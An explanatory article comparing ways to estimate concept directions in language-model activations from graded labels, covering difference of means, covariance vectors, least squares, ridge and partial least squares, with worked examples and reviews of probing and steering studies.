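# Estimating concept directions in neural activations from graded labels

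## Activations, graded labels and the directions fitted to them

A concept direction is a vector inside a neural network that researchers take to represent some property of what the network reads or does, such as how uncertain a language model is about its answer or how harmful the answer is. To estimate the vector, researchers run a set of texts through the network, record its internal state on each text, label each text, and look for the direction in which the internal states shift as the label changes. The usual method needs yes-or-no labels, but uncertainty and harmfulness are usually given as numbers, and there is more than one way to estimate a direction from numbers.

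A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds a list of d numbers for every token, where d is usually in the thousands. This list is the activation, h. Every layer and token position has its own h, so getting one activation per text requires choosing a layer and then either picking a position or pooling several. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) tried the last token, the mean over tokens and the maximum, and found that the best choice varied with the model and the concept.

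Geometrically, h is a point in d-dimensional space. A concept is a direction in this space if there is a unit vector v such that moving the point along v increases the concept, wherever the point started. The dot product v·h then gives the amount of the concept. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) states the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that language models represent semantic concepts as fixed linear directions in activation space. A fitted direction that predicts a concept well is only partial support for this hypothesis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) warns that a probe (a simple model trained to predict a concept from activations) finds correlations. It can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the network's output.

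People want these directions for two purposes. The first is detection, which means projecting a new activation onto v and reading off the number. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed h. The detector in *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) is a single dot product with a vector computed from fifty labelled examples. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built monitors for conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, using about a millionth of the computation needed to ask another language model. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, their best probe, which also learns how to weight the tokens, caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

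The other purpose is steering, which means changing the activation while the model is generating text. The activation h is replaced with h + αv, where the magnitude of α sets the strength of the change and its sign sets the direction. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), adding vectors from high-confidence and low-confidence trials at a token next to the model's answer markedly raised or lowered the confidence rating the model then wrote. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25 and absent when the vectors were added one token later.

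A vector can be good for steering a model but bad for detecting a concept. Hsu and colleagues tested directions that two fine-tuning methods had learned. These directions steered their models well, but as detectors they did only slightly better than random directions.

### Where the grades come from

All of these methods need a labelling rule that assigns each example a value of the concept. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no label is a special case of this. A graded label is a numerical score y, and most come from four sources.

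Entropy is the one that needs no judge. To compute the semantic entropy of a model's answers to a question, as *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) sets out, one samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and takes the entropy of the group shares q:

H = −(q₁ log₂ q₁ + q₂ log₂ q₂ + …)

With five samples, the score is 0 bits if all five agree, 1.37 bits if three agree and the other two differ from them and from each other, and log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, if no two agree. A related measure that takes less computation is the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token. *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026) uses this entropy as a training signal because it is available for every token without annotation.

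Graded labels can also come from the confidence that a model states when asked. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) ranks question-answering trials by this confidence and derives a steering vector from the ranking. It also derives a second vector from a different measure of confidence and splits the two vectors into a shared part and two remainders, so different measures of confidence can give different directions.

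Harmfulness is usually graded by another language model. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a model on narrow collections of bad material, such as insecure code or risky financial advice. They then asked it 350 questions and had GPT-4o mini rate each answer from 1 (fully harmless) to 5 (highly harmful).

Graded labels can also be average human ratings, such as the ratings of how dangerous an animal is in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024). In the paper's illustration, a dolphin is rated 2.1 and a tiger 4.9 on a scale of 1 to 5.

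The tiger's 4.9 is a score of the input, so it stays the same whichever model processes the word. Entropy and stated confidence are scores of the model's own behaviour, so they change if the model is replaced or its sampling is made more random, even when the questions stay the same. A judge's harmfulness score is a score of the input if the judge rates the user's request, and of the model's behaviour if it rates the reply.

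Whether the labels score the input or the network's behaviour affects what a fitted direction could mean. A direction fitted to scores of the input can show at most that the network registers a property of the text it is given. When the labels score behaviour, the activation may come before the behaviour and help to cause it, which is why steering is attractive. Whether it comes first depends on where one reads h. Weckauff and colleagues average the activations over the tokens of the answer, when the network has already processed the text that the judge rates, so their score of behaviour is close to a score of input. Scores of behaviour are also noisy in a way that ratings of tigers are not, because a model's answers to the same question vary. In the same experiments, every model looked more harmful when the researchers kept the worst of ten answers to a question than when they took one,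 so a single rating only roughly measures how the model tends to answer.

### Two choices and four estimators

Suppose now that the examples are in hand: n pairs (hᵢ, yᵢ), each an activation and its score. Write h̄ and ȳ for the averages. Two summaries of the data do nearly all the work. The covariance of the activations is the d × d matrix

Σ = average of (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ

and for any unit vector v, the number vᵀΣv is the variance of the activations along v. The covariance vector is

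c = Cov(h, y) = average of (yᵢ − ȳ)(hᵢ − h̄).

Each example's activation is weighted in c by the example's score minus the average score, so examples with above-average scores move c towards their activations and those with below-average scores move it away.

Estimating a direction from the activations and grades involves two choices. The first is whether to keep the grades as they are or split them at a threshold τ, so that z = 1 when y ≥ τ and z = 0 otherwise. Let m₁ and m₀ be the mean activations of the groups with z = 1 and z = 0. The second choice is whether to whiten by multiplying by Σ⁻¹, which gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. The two choices are independent, so there are four estimators.

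| | Not whitened | Whitened |
|---|---|---|
| **Score cut in two** | Difference of means: m₁ − m₀ | Fisher's discriminant: Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀) |
| **Score kept graded** | Covariance vector: c | Least squares: Σ⁻¹c |

Only the direction matters, so each estimator is followed by a rescaling to length one.

The top row is really the bottom row with z in place of y. If a share p of the examples has z = 1, those examples enter Cov(h, z) with weight 1 − p and the rest with weight −p, and the average works out as

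Cov(h, z) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

So for a two-valued label, the difference of means points in the same direction as the covariance vector. Textbooks usually write Fisher's discriminant with the within-group covariance W instead of the overall covariance Σ, but both give the same direction. With δ = m₁ − m₀, we have Σ = W + p(1 − p)δδᵀ, so ΣW⁻¹δ is a multiple of δ, and Σ⁻¹δ is a multiple of W⁻¹δ. The last cell, least squares, is the weight vector w that minimises the average of (yᵢ − a − w·hᵢ)², where a is a constant. It gives the best linear predictor of the score.

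Cutting graded labels into two groups changes how much weight each answer gets in the fitted direction. Suppose five answers are rated 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the cut puts ratings of 3 and above in the high group. The difference of means gives the answers rated 3, 4 and 5 a weight of 1/3 each, and the other two a weight of −1/2 each. The covariance vector uses the original grades and weights the five answers in the proportions −2, −1, 0, 1, 2. The answer rated 3 therefore gets the same weight as the answer rated 5 under the cut, but zero weight when the grades are kept.

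Three studies had graded labels but reduced them to two classes before fitting. Where to put the cut between classes is often a matter of convenience. Weckauff and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it scores above 3 when they report how often a model misbehaves, but if it scores 3 or above when they compute their harmfulness direction, so an answer rated 3 is harmful only in the second calculation. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o score the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, then discarded those scored from 4 to 7. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) computes semantic entropy and uses a threshold to divide it into high and low.

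Whitening can change the fitted direction much more than cutting does. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances 100 and 1, and a score y with standard deviation 2 has a correlation of 0.5 with each. Then c = (10, 1), which points almost entirely along the first coordinate, while Σ⁻¹c = (0.1, 1) points almost entirely along the second. The angle between them is 79 degrees. Both coordinates are equally informative about the score, but the unwhitened vector gives more weight to the one that varies more, and the whitened vector gives more weight to the one where a unit change predicts a larger change in y. If the activations varied equally in all directions, Σ would be a multiple of the identity matrix and the two columns of the table would agree.

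In practice the right-hand column needs some help. With no more examples than dimensions Σ has no inverse, and the standard remedy is ridge regression, which penalises large weights and replaces Σ by Σ + λI:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹c.

When λ is tiny, ridge regression gives the least-squares direction, and as λ grows the direction turns towards c. Ridge directions therefore range between those in the two columns, and two people who both report "a ridge probe" may have fitted quite different directions with different values of λ.

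### Debates that change both at once

Comparing the difference of means with a regression on the score changes two things at once, because the regression both uses the grades and whitens the activations. The result is often treated as evidence about graded labels alone. If the regression does better, the gain may have come from the grades, from whitening, or from one helping more than the other hurt.

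Erk and Apidianaki's baseline averages the differences between a few pairs of opposed words, such as *safe* and *dangerous*. Their alternative is a least-squares fit to human ratings, which they also combine with the word pairs. The combined version does markedly better than the baseline, particularly where the word pairs alone did badly. Because it also uses grades, whitens, and draws on many more words than the baseline, we cannot attribute the improvement to any one of these differences.

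Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, come closer to changing only one thing. They grade the model's behaviour on each prompt by the probability that its next word is female minus the probability that it is male, and weight the activations by that score. They do not whiten the activations. Compared with the difference of means, their method raised the correlation between projection and score from 0.69 to 0.88 on Qwen-7B and from 0.84 to 0.98 on Llama-3.1-8B, but did not change it on two of the eight models. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the weighting, because the method also measures activations relative to the average neutral prompt, and for most of the models the two vectors come from different layers.

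*Refusal Steering* (2025), which concerns vectors that control whether a model refuses to answer, comes closest of any work to filling in the table. It defines a plain mean difference, a weighted mean difference and a ridge version of each. These match the table only loosely, because the ridge versions whiten with the covariance of the negative class alone.

### How two-valued labels became the habit

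*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim et al., 2017) introduced concept activation vectors for image classifiers. To test whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The concept activation vector is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The analyst then shifts the activations of zebra pictures slightly along this vector and checks whether the network's score for "zebra" goes up. In the paper's experiments, about 30 pictures were enough for a concept. Because a random set of pictures also yields a vector, Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random counterexamples, and kept only concepts whose effect was consistent.

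That procedure didn't need graded labels, because a picture was either in the analyst's collection or not. Within a year, *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) replaced the classifier with least squares to handle measurements from medical images, such as the area of cell nuclei. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) also matched the method to the label, using a linear predictor for continuous chess concepts and a logistic one for binary concepts.

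Work on language models mostly did not adopt graded labels. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *BoRP* that probing has stayed predominantly binary, and *Selective Steering* (2026) calls the difference of means the most established way to construct a steering vector.

### Four positions

Current opinion divides roughly four ways.

- Take the difference of means, because it is simple and has worked; *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adopts it on just those grounds.
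- Regress on the score, because the grades hold information that a cut destroys. Sun and colleagues do this when they predict users' satisfaction, on a scale of 1 to 5, from a model's activations.
- Fit a subspace, because one direction may be too few. *U-Space* (2026) reads a single uncertainty score from a space with four category directions, ambiguity among them, and steers along each category separately.
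- Doubt that behaviour identifies any direction, because, as Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue, infinitely many different vectors can steer a model to practically the same outputs.

Some of the disagreement is about the goal. The direction along which activations move when a concept changes (the pattern) generally differs from the direction that best predicts the concept (the filter), and someone who wants to steer a model may want a different direction from someone building a detector. The rest is about evidence. Regression provably recovers the right direction, or the right subspace, under assumptions about the distribution of activations that may not hold in a language model. Whitening requires an estimate of Σ, a matrix with millions of entries, from what may be a few hundred labelled examples. Scores also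 usually vary along with other properties. If harmful answers also tend to be long, any of the four estimators can pick up length along with harm, possibly to different degrees.

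## The case for taking a difference of means

The difference of means compares two groups of examples, so anyone with graded scores has to form two groups first. The procedure takes four steps.

1. Form a high group and a low group. One can cut the scores at a threshold, keep only the highest and lowest scores and drop the middle, or set the scores aside and write matched pairs of texts, one with the property and one without.
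2. Run every text through the model and record the activation h at a chosen layer and token position.
3. Average the activations within each group and subtract, which gives δ = m₁ − m₀.
4. Divide δ by its length to get a unit vector.

The arithmetic is trivial. Most of what can go wrong goes wrong in the first two steps.

### What the choices change

If the average activation changes linearly with the score, so that it equals a + yb at score y, then the difference between the two group means is b multiplied by the gap between the groups' average scores. Every split therefore gives the same direction apart from noise. The choice of split affects only how precisely the direction is estimated. Dropping the examples with middling scores leaves fewer examples but widens the gap.

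If the path bends, the direction depends on where the ratings are split. Suppose a judge rates five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for harmfulness, and their activations have two coordinates. The first coordinate equals the rating. The second is 4 for the answer rated 5 and 0 for the rest, perhaps because only the worst answer contains usable instructions. Putting ratings of 3 and above in the high group gives a direction 28 degrees from the first axis. Comparing the 5 with the 1 gives 45 degrees, and comparing the 5 with all the others gives 58. The covariance vector, which uses the grades without splitting them, lies at 39 degrees. The choice of cut therefore partly determines which concept the vector represents, and a high threshold tilts it towards whatever distinguishes the extreme cases.

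Matched pairs of texts need no score threshold and hold content fixed. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) used 100 pairs for each property they wanted to control in summaries, such as sentiment or readability. The two texts in a pair differed mainly in that property. If the topic shifts both activations in a pair by the same amount, its effect cancels in the subtraction. With thresholded scores, the effect cancels only if the high and low groups contain the same mix of topics. However, activations from ready-made pairs reflect how the network responds to text it reads, and they may differ when it is about to write such text itself.

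Some researchers combine designed contrasts with graded scores. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) prompt a model to display a character trait in one set of runs and to avoid it in another. A second language model scores every response for the trait from 0 to 100. The researchers keep responses that score above 50 from the first set and below 50 from the second, average the activations over each response's tokens, and take the difference between the two group means. They use the scores only to select responses, so a response that scores 55 counts as much as one that scores 95.

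Token position can matter more than any of this. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 512 concepts and varied the token at which they read the activations. For fears, such as a fear of marriage, steering worked 75% of the time when they read at the marker that opens the assistant turn's header, and 9% of the time one token later. For moods, it worked 73% of the time at that opening marker and 99% at the marker that closes the header. These figures come from a nonlinear estimator, but differences of means showed a similar trend. A ranking of estimators at one token position may therefore not hold at another.

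The last step, normalising, discards the distance between the groups. Braun and colleagues skip it, so a steering strength of 1 moves an activation by the average gap between their positive and negative texts. With a unit vector, the researcher has to find a suitable strength by trial.

### Why its users prefer it

The difference of means is appealing mostly for practical reasons. It subtracts one group's average activation from the other's, with no penalty to choose or optimiser to run, so two people with the same groups and activations get the same vector. It also doesn't use the covariance matrix Σ, so it works with fewer examples than dimensions.

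Training a classifier requires choosing settings, such as the number of training steps. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, point out that a classifier starting from zero weights takes its first step roughly along the difference of means. In logistic regression, zero weights give every example a probability of 1/2, so with balanced groups the gradient of the loss is −(m₁ − m₀)/4 and the first step goes exactly along δ. Later steps can move the weights well away from that direction, especially when there are few examples. On this view, the difference of means is the direction found by a classifier whose training stopped before it could overfit.

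Im and Li also prove that the difference of means is, in one sense, the optimal steering vector. Suppose each negative activation h₋ has a positive partner h₊, and we want one vector v that minimises the average squared distance between h₋ + v and h₊. The best v is the average of h₊ − h₋, which equals the difference of means. This follows because an average minimises squared error, and it holds for any distribution with finite means. The theorem does not address whether moving the activations changes the model's behaviour.

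### The worst-case argument

In 2023, Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI published a stronger argument, which concerns how the model uses its activations. Suppose the model computes a linear score for the concept, η(h) = β·h + a, from the activation h. The researcher doesn't know β, and the labels may be noisy or may represent a slightly different concept from the one the model uses, as when labels of truth reflect human misconceptions. Adding s times a unit vector u to the activation changes the score by s(β·u), so the researcher wants to choose u to maximize the worst-case value of β·u.

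Besides linearity, Belrose assumes that η predicts the researcher's labels with a lower average loss than any constant does. The loss must be convex and must never rise as the score moves towards the correct label. The usual loss for logistic regression meets both conditions.

It follows that β·δ is positive. If it were zero or negative, η would average no higher on the positive examples than on the negative ones. Because the loss is convex, replacing each example's score with its group's average cannot raise the average loss (Jensen's inequality). Replacing both group averages with the overall average then raises the positives' score or leaves it unchanged, and lowers the negatives' score or leaves it unchanged, so again the loss cannot rise. Every example now has the same score, so some constant does at least as well as η, which contradicts the assumption.

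Belrose also proves the converse, that any β with β·δ > 0 beats a constant after suitable rescaling and shifting. The unknown β can therefore be any vector with β·δ > 0, and u = δ/|δ| is the only choice that raises the model's score for every such β. If u tilts even slightly away from δ, adding it lowers the score for some allowed β. For example, if δ = (1, 0), tilting u by 10 degrees gives (0.985, 0.174). The vector β = (0.1, −1) is allowed because β·δ = 0.1, but β·u is about −0.08, so adding u lowers the score.

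The guarantee covers only the direction of the push and sets no minimum size, because β·δ can be positive but tiny. It also applies equally to a β that barely beats a constant and one that predicts the labels almost perfectly. Someone with good evidence about β should use that evidence, because the most effective unit vector for a known β points along β. In a real model, the activation passes through further nonlinear layers, so a single β is at best an approximation.

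For graded scores, the argument supports leaving out the whitening, and gives no reason to cut the scores in two. Let y be the graded score and use squared error as the loss. If η beats every constant, then

βᵀΣβ − 2β·c < 0,

where c is the covariance vector. The first term is never negative, so β·c must be positive, and the rest of the proof goes through with c in place of δ. The direction that is safest in the worst case is then the covariance vector, which needs no matrix inverse either.

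### What erasure adds

In *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023), Belrose and colleagues call a concept linearly erased when no linear predictor can predict it better than a constant, under any convex loss. They prove that this happens exactly when every class has the same mean activation. An edit therefore linearly erases a two-valued concept if and only if it reduces the difference of means δ to zero.

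Many edits do this. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance, among edits of the form Ph + b. For two classes it works out as

h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − h̄)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction uses the whitened vector Σ⁻¹δ, which is Fisher's discriminant, to measure how much of the concept h contains. The edit then moves h along the difference of means, δ. Making the smallest edit therefore requires an estimate of Σ. The two vectors are the same when the activations have mean zero and identity covariance, and *MidSteer* (2026) proves that erasing with the ordinary steering vector is then the same as LEACE. The smallest edit also doesn't require Σ if each example's label is known at the time of the edit. A follow-up post from EleutherAI shows that, in this case, with balanced classes, the edit subtracts δ/2 from every positive activation and adds δ/2 to every negative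 one.

LEACE also accepts graded scores. Its optimisation theorem requires only zero covariance between the edited activations and the score, so c replaces δ, and after the edit no linear regression on the activations predicts the score better than the average score does. But with graded scores, zero covariance no longer guarantees equal group means. If the activations for answers rated 3 are separated from those for both the 1s and the 5s, their mean can still differ from the rest after the edit.

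*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank examples when the group means are equal. Suppose every negative example projects to 0, while 90% of the positives project to 1 and the other 10% to −9. Both groups average 0, but a random positive outranks a random negative 90% of the time.

### How it does in tests

The best-known comparison, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), tests detection and steering separately on 500 concepts. Each concept has 144 training texts, half of them positive. The models are the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, each read at two layers. The linear probe is a logistic classifier trained on the same labels. *AXBENCH* measures detection by AUROC, the chance that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one. For steering, a language model gives each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing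 the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently, and the score is their harmonic mean. *AXBENCH* tunes each method's steering strength on half of the instructions and tests it on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
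| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The difference of means ties with the probe for detection and scores more than twice as high for steering. It is still a weak way to steer, since asking for the concept in the prompt scores nearly four times as high. The tie in detection is also limited evidence that the two methods are equally good. A classifier that only counts words scores 0.914, so vocabulary alone is enough to detect most of these concepts, which leaves little room for a better estimator to score higher. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive training texts and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so the vectors may partly encode which model wrote the text.

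Im and Li tested steering on seven behaviours, including refusal, corrigibility and wealth-seeking, in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They steered at the same layer for every method and chose each vector's strength on a validation set. For all seven behaviours, the model chose the intended answer to two-option questions more often when steered with the difference of means than with a classifier's weights. The difference of means averaged 75% and the classifier's weights averaged 57%. The margin ranged from 8 percentage points for corrigibility and wealth-seeking to 44 for self-awareness. Vectors from principal component analysis, which follow the direction of greatest variance, averaged between 53% and 54%.

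Both studies compare fixed endpoints, but Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, varied the amount of whitening continuously, from a nearly full Fisher's discriminant to the plain difference of means, in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared steering effects at an equal disturbance to the model's predictions on unrelated text, so that no vector could look better only because it was applied more strongly. The difference of means was clearly worse for detection, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89 on truthfulness and sentiment, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the best whitened direction. The tie in AxBench therefore does not hold in general.

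The steering result held up better. On truthfulness, no direction clearly steered better than the difference of means, and the best detector had only 21% to 64% of its steering effect. On sentiment, a lightly whitened direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, but that gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when Sadeghi and Becker matched the texts used for fitting and for steering.

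The difference of means also does worse than other methods on some steering tasks. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) steered two models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript and had GPT-4o rate the results. Linear and logistic regression both did better than the difference of means, though all the methods did about equally well on translation between human languages. In image models, *SwordBench* (2026) finds that trained linear classifiers detect concepts best, particularly where concepts tend to occur together, while simpler statistical methods find more accurate directions in cleaner data.

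Two other papers try to predict when a difference of means will steer well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that a behaviour is easier to steer if its positive and negative examples separate well along the line between their means. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) applies the model's output layer to intermediate activations. The difference of means steers well when the concept can be read from the result, and fails when only a nonlinear readout finds it.

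All of these comparisons use vectors fitted to two-valued labels. They are evidence about whitening and training a classifier, but not about what a researcher loses by reducing a graded score to two values.

### The objection about grades

Beaglehole and colleagues list the difference of means among the methods that rely on binary classes and so cannot learn from graded signals. They fitted their own estimator, which can use such signals, to Amazon reviews rated from 1 to 5. The resulting vectors steered two models to write reviews across that range, including moderately good and moderately bad ones.

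The objection is literally correct, because the method ignores an example's grade once the example is in the high group. Defenders can reply that not much is lost, since comparing the two tails at least keeps mild examples from counting as much as extreme ones and usually loses less precision than splitting the examples at the middle. Graded control also doesn't require graded labels. Braun and colleagues used only their designed pairs to steer a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as it summarised news articles. At strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the average sentiment of the summaries was −0.55, −0.30, −0.08, 0.20 and 0.79. Beyond a strength of 2 in either direction, the text deteriorated into repetition and invented facts. The review experiment doesn't show that the grades were needed, because it didn't include a difference of means between five-star and one-star reviews.

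The reply is strongest for properties like sentiment, where anyone can write a cheerful and a gloomy version of the same text. It is weaker for entropy, because nobody can tell from a question alone how much a given model's answers to it will vary. One has to sample the answers first, which already gives a graded score for every question.

Binary labels can discard information even in designed pairs. Davarmanesh and colleagues started with an ordinary contrast in which half the prompts opened with an instruction, such as to play someone who is afraid of marriage. The instruction affected some prompts much more than others. When they replaced the label 1 with a measure of how strongly the model attended to the instruction, steering improved for both their nonlinear estimator and linear regression.

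## The case for regressing on the graded score

People who regress on the score object first to the threshold that binary labels require. If a judge rates answers from 0 to 100, a cut at 50 is no easier to defend than one at 40 or 60. With a cut at 50, an answer rated 51 gets the same label as one rated 100 and the opposite label from one rated 49. Dropping the middle of the scale, as McKenzie and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but the answers in the middle are the hardest for a monitor to classify.

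Some properties also have no natural boundary. Pathologists grade a breast tumour partly by the size of its cell nuclei, and Graziani and colleagues argue that it is counterintuitive to describe such a measurement as present or absent. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) criticise work that treats personality traits as on or off for the same reason. A regression also predicts in the units of the score, so a monitor's operator can raise the alarm threshold from 6 to 7 without fitting a new vector.

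Regression avoids an arbitrary threshold but assumes that the scores are evenly spaced. Least squares treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and a judge's ratings may not be spaced like that. Uneven spacing doesn't change the estimated direction if the average of the activation h moves along a straight line, a + yb, as the score y rises. Replacing y with any increasing function g(y) then gives Cov(h, g(y)) = Cov(y, g(y)) b, which still points along b. If the average follows a curve instead, rescaling the scores changes the direction, much as moving a threshold does.

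### Least squares, ridge regression and partial least squares

Ordinary least squares solves Σw = c, where c is the covariance vector. Each weight is the change in the predicted score when one coordinate rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. If two coordinates usually rise together but the score depends on only one of them, the covariance vector points partly along both, while least squares puts all the weight on the coordinate that matters.

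The ridge vector, w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹c, turns from the least-squares direction towards c as the penalty λ grows. To see how, let u₁, u₂ and so on be the eigenvectors of Σ, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the variances along them. Then

w = [(u₁·c)/(s₁ + λ)] u₁ + [(u₂·c)/(s₂ + λ)] u₂ + …

Ridge regression therefore whitens the directions with variances well above λ, because it divides each by nearly its own variance. It barely changes the relative weights of directions with variances well below λ, because it divides them all by nearly λ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the angle between w and c cannot increase as λ grows.

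The earlier example had two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1, and c = (10, 1). As λ rises, the direction swings from the second axis almost to the first:

| λ | Angle from the first axis | Correlation of the projection with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | 84° | 0.71 |
| 1 | 79° | 0.67 |
| 10 | 45° | 0.55 |
| 100 | 11° | 0.51 |
| very large (covariance vector) | 6° | 0.50 |

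These correlations assume that Σ and c are known exactly. With few examples, errors in estimating the small variances make least squares unreliable, and a positive λ often predicts new examples better. Researchers therefore tend to choose λ by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data and checking predictions on the rest. The choice of λ also determines the direction, but predictive accuracy can be a poor way to choose a direction. Going from λ = 100 to λ = 10 improves the correlation by only 0.04 but turns the direction by 34 degrees.

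*Molecules Meet Language* (2026) advises against ridge regression when the fitted vector will also be used for steering, because the penalty is "not geometrically neutral", and uses ordinary least squares instead. But ordinary least squares (λ = 0) is not neutral either, since it whitens the activations more than ridge regression with any positive λ.

Partial least squares covers the same range in steps. Its first component is c rescaled to length one, which is the unit vector whose projection has the largest covariance with the score. The method then removes what that component explains from the data and repeats the search on the remainder. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (Lenartowicz and Plisiecki, 2026) explains that the first K components span the same space as c, Σc, Σ²c, up to Σᴷ⁻¹c, and that the fit approaches ordinary least squares as K grows. In the example above,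 two components are enough, because the least-squares vector (0.1, 1) equals 1.01c − 0.01Σc. Multiplying c by Σ enlarges the high-variance coordinate relative to the other, so subtracting a small multiple of Σc removes most of that coordinate from c.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki point out that a score that depends on a single linear direction can still take several components to recover when the coordinates are correlated. They predicted ratings of words' pleasantness from word embeddings. Adding components beyond the second raised the cross-validated R² (the share of the variation that the fit explains) only from 0.601 to 0.625, though their tests found the third and fourth components highly significant.

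Partial least squares has been used on language models. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) uses it to look for directions that vary with numerical properties of things mentioned in a text, and *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) recommends it when there are more dimensions than examples. The one-component version is the most interesting for the dispute with the difference of means because it uses the grades and does no whitening, so someone who accepts Belrose's worst-case argument can still regress on the score.

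### Regressions with no thresholded rival

Most of the studies that regress on graded scores show that the method works, but don't test whether it works better than splitting the scores at a cutoff. Graziani and colleagues started with an image network that classified patches of breast tissue as tumour or not, with 92% accuracy. On 300 further patches with outlined nuclei, they computed six measurements, including average area and several measures of texture. For each measurement, they fitted a regression concept vector to the activations at a layer by least squares. A small step along the vector towards higher texture contrast raised the network's tumour output for about 75% of test patches. A step towards higher texture correlation, a measure of how closely neighbouring pixels match in brightness, raised it for only about 10%.

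R² also helped show when a vector was unreliable. For the Euler number, a count related to holes in the nuclei, R² was unstable and close to zero on average, and Graziani and colleagues suspected that the fitted vectors were random. They multiplied their relevance score by R² so that a badly fitted concept would get a low score. They did not fit a second set of vectors to nuclei labelled only as large or small, so the study cannot show what the grades contributed. The whitening is also hard to determine, because a flattened layer of this network has far more than 300 coordinates. Infinitely many weight vectors therefore fit 300 measurements exactly, and the result depends on which one the software returns.

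The best-known application to language models is Kim, Evans and Schein's *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked three 7-billion-parameter models for a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all of them members of the 2019–2021 Congress. They labeled each politician with a DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists compute from voting records on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They then fitted a separate ridge regression to the activations of each attention head, a unit within a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. On politicians held out of the fit, the best head in each model gave predictions with a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores. Averaging the predictions of the best 32 heads raised this to between 0.86 and 0.89. The same averages ranked 400 news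 outlets by political slant with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, although the regressions had been fitted only to politicians.

These correlations don't show that the probes can distinguish a moderate Democrat from a left-wing one. The two parties in that Congress were of similar size and their scores hardly overlap, so a predictor using only each politician's party would reach a rank correlation of about √3/2, or 0.87. Binary party labels might have given much the same vectors.

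Kim and colleagues tested the effect of the score's scale by cubing the scores, which keeps their order but stretches the extremes relative to the centre. The best rank correlations stayed near 0.84, but R² fell from about 0.8 to about 0.6. With randomly shuffled scores, the rank correlation was about 0.15.

Their penalty shows that a reported λ means little on its own. They chose λ = 1 by cross-validation, but they sum the squared errors instead of averaging them, so their λ is 1/552, or about 0.002, in the notation used here. Whether that penalty is light or heavy depends on how much each head's activations vary.

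Kim and colleagues steered the models by adding multiples of the fitted weights to the most predictive heads while the models wrote about nine issues, such as immigration and gun control. GPT-4o rated the slant of all 1,134 essays on a seven-point scale, and in a sample its ratings agreed closely with those of ten human raters. The correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. For some issues, steering toward liberal views also made the essays longer.

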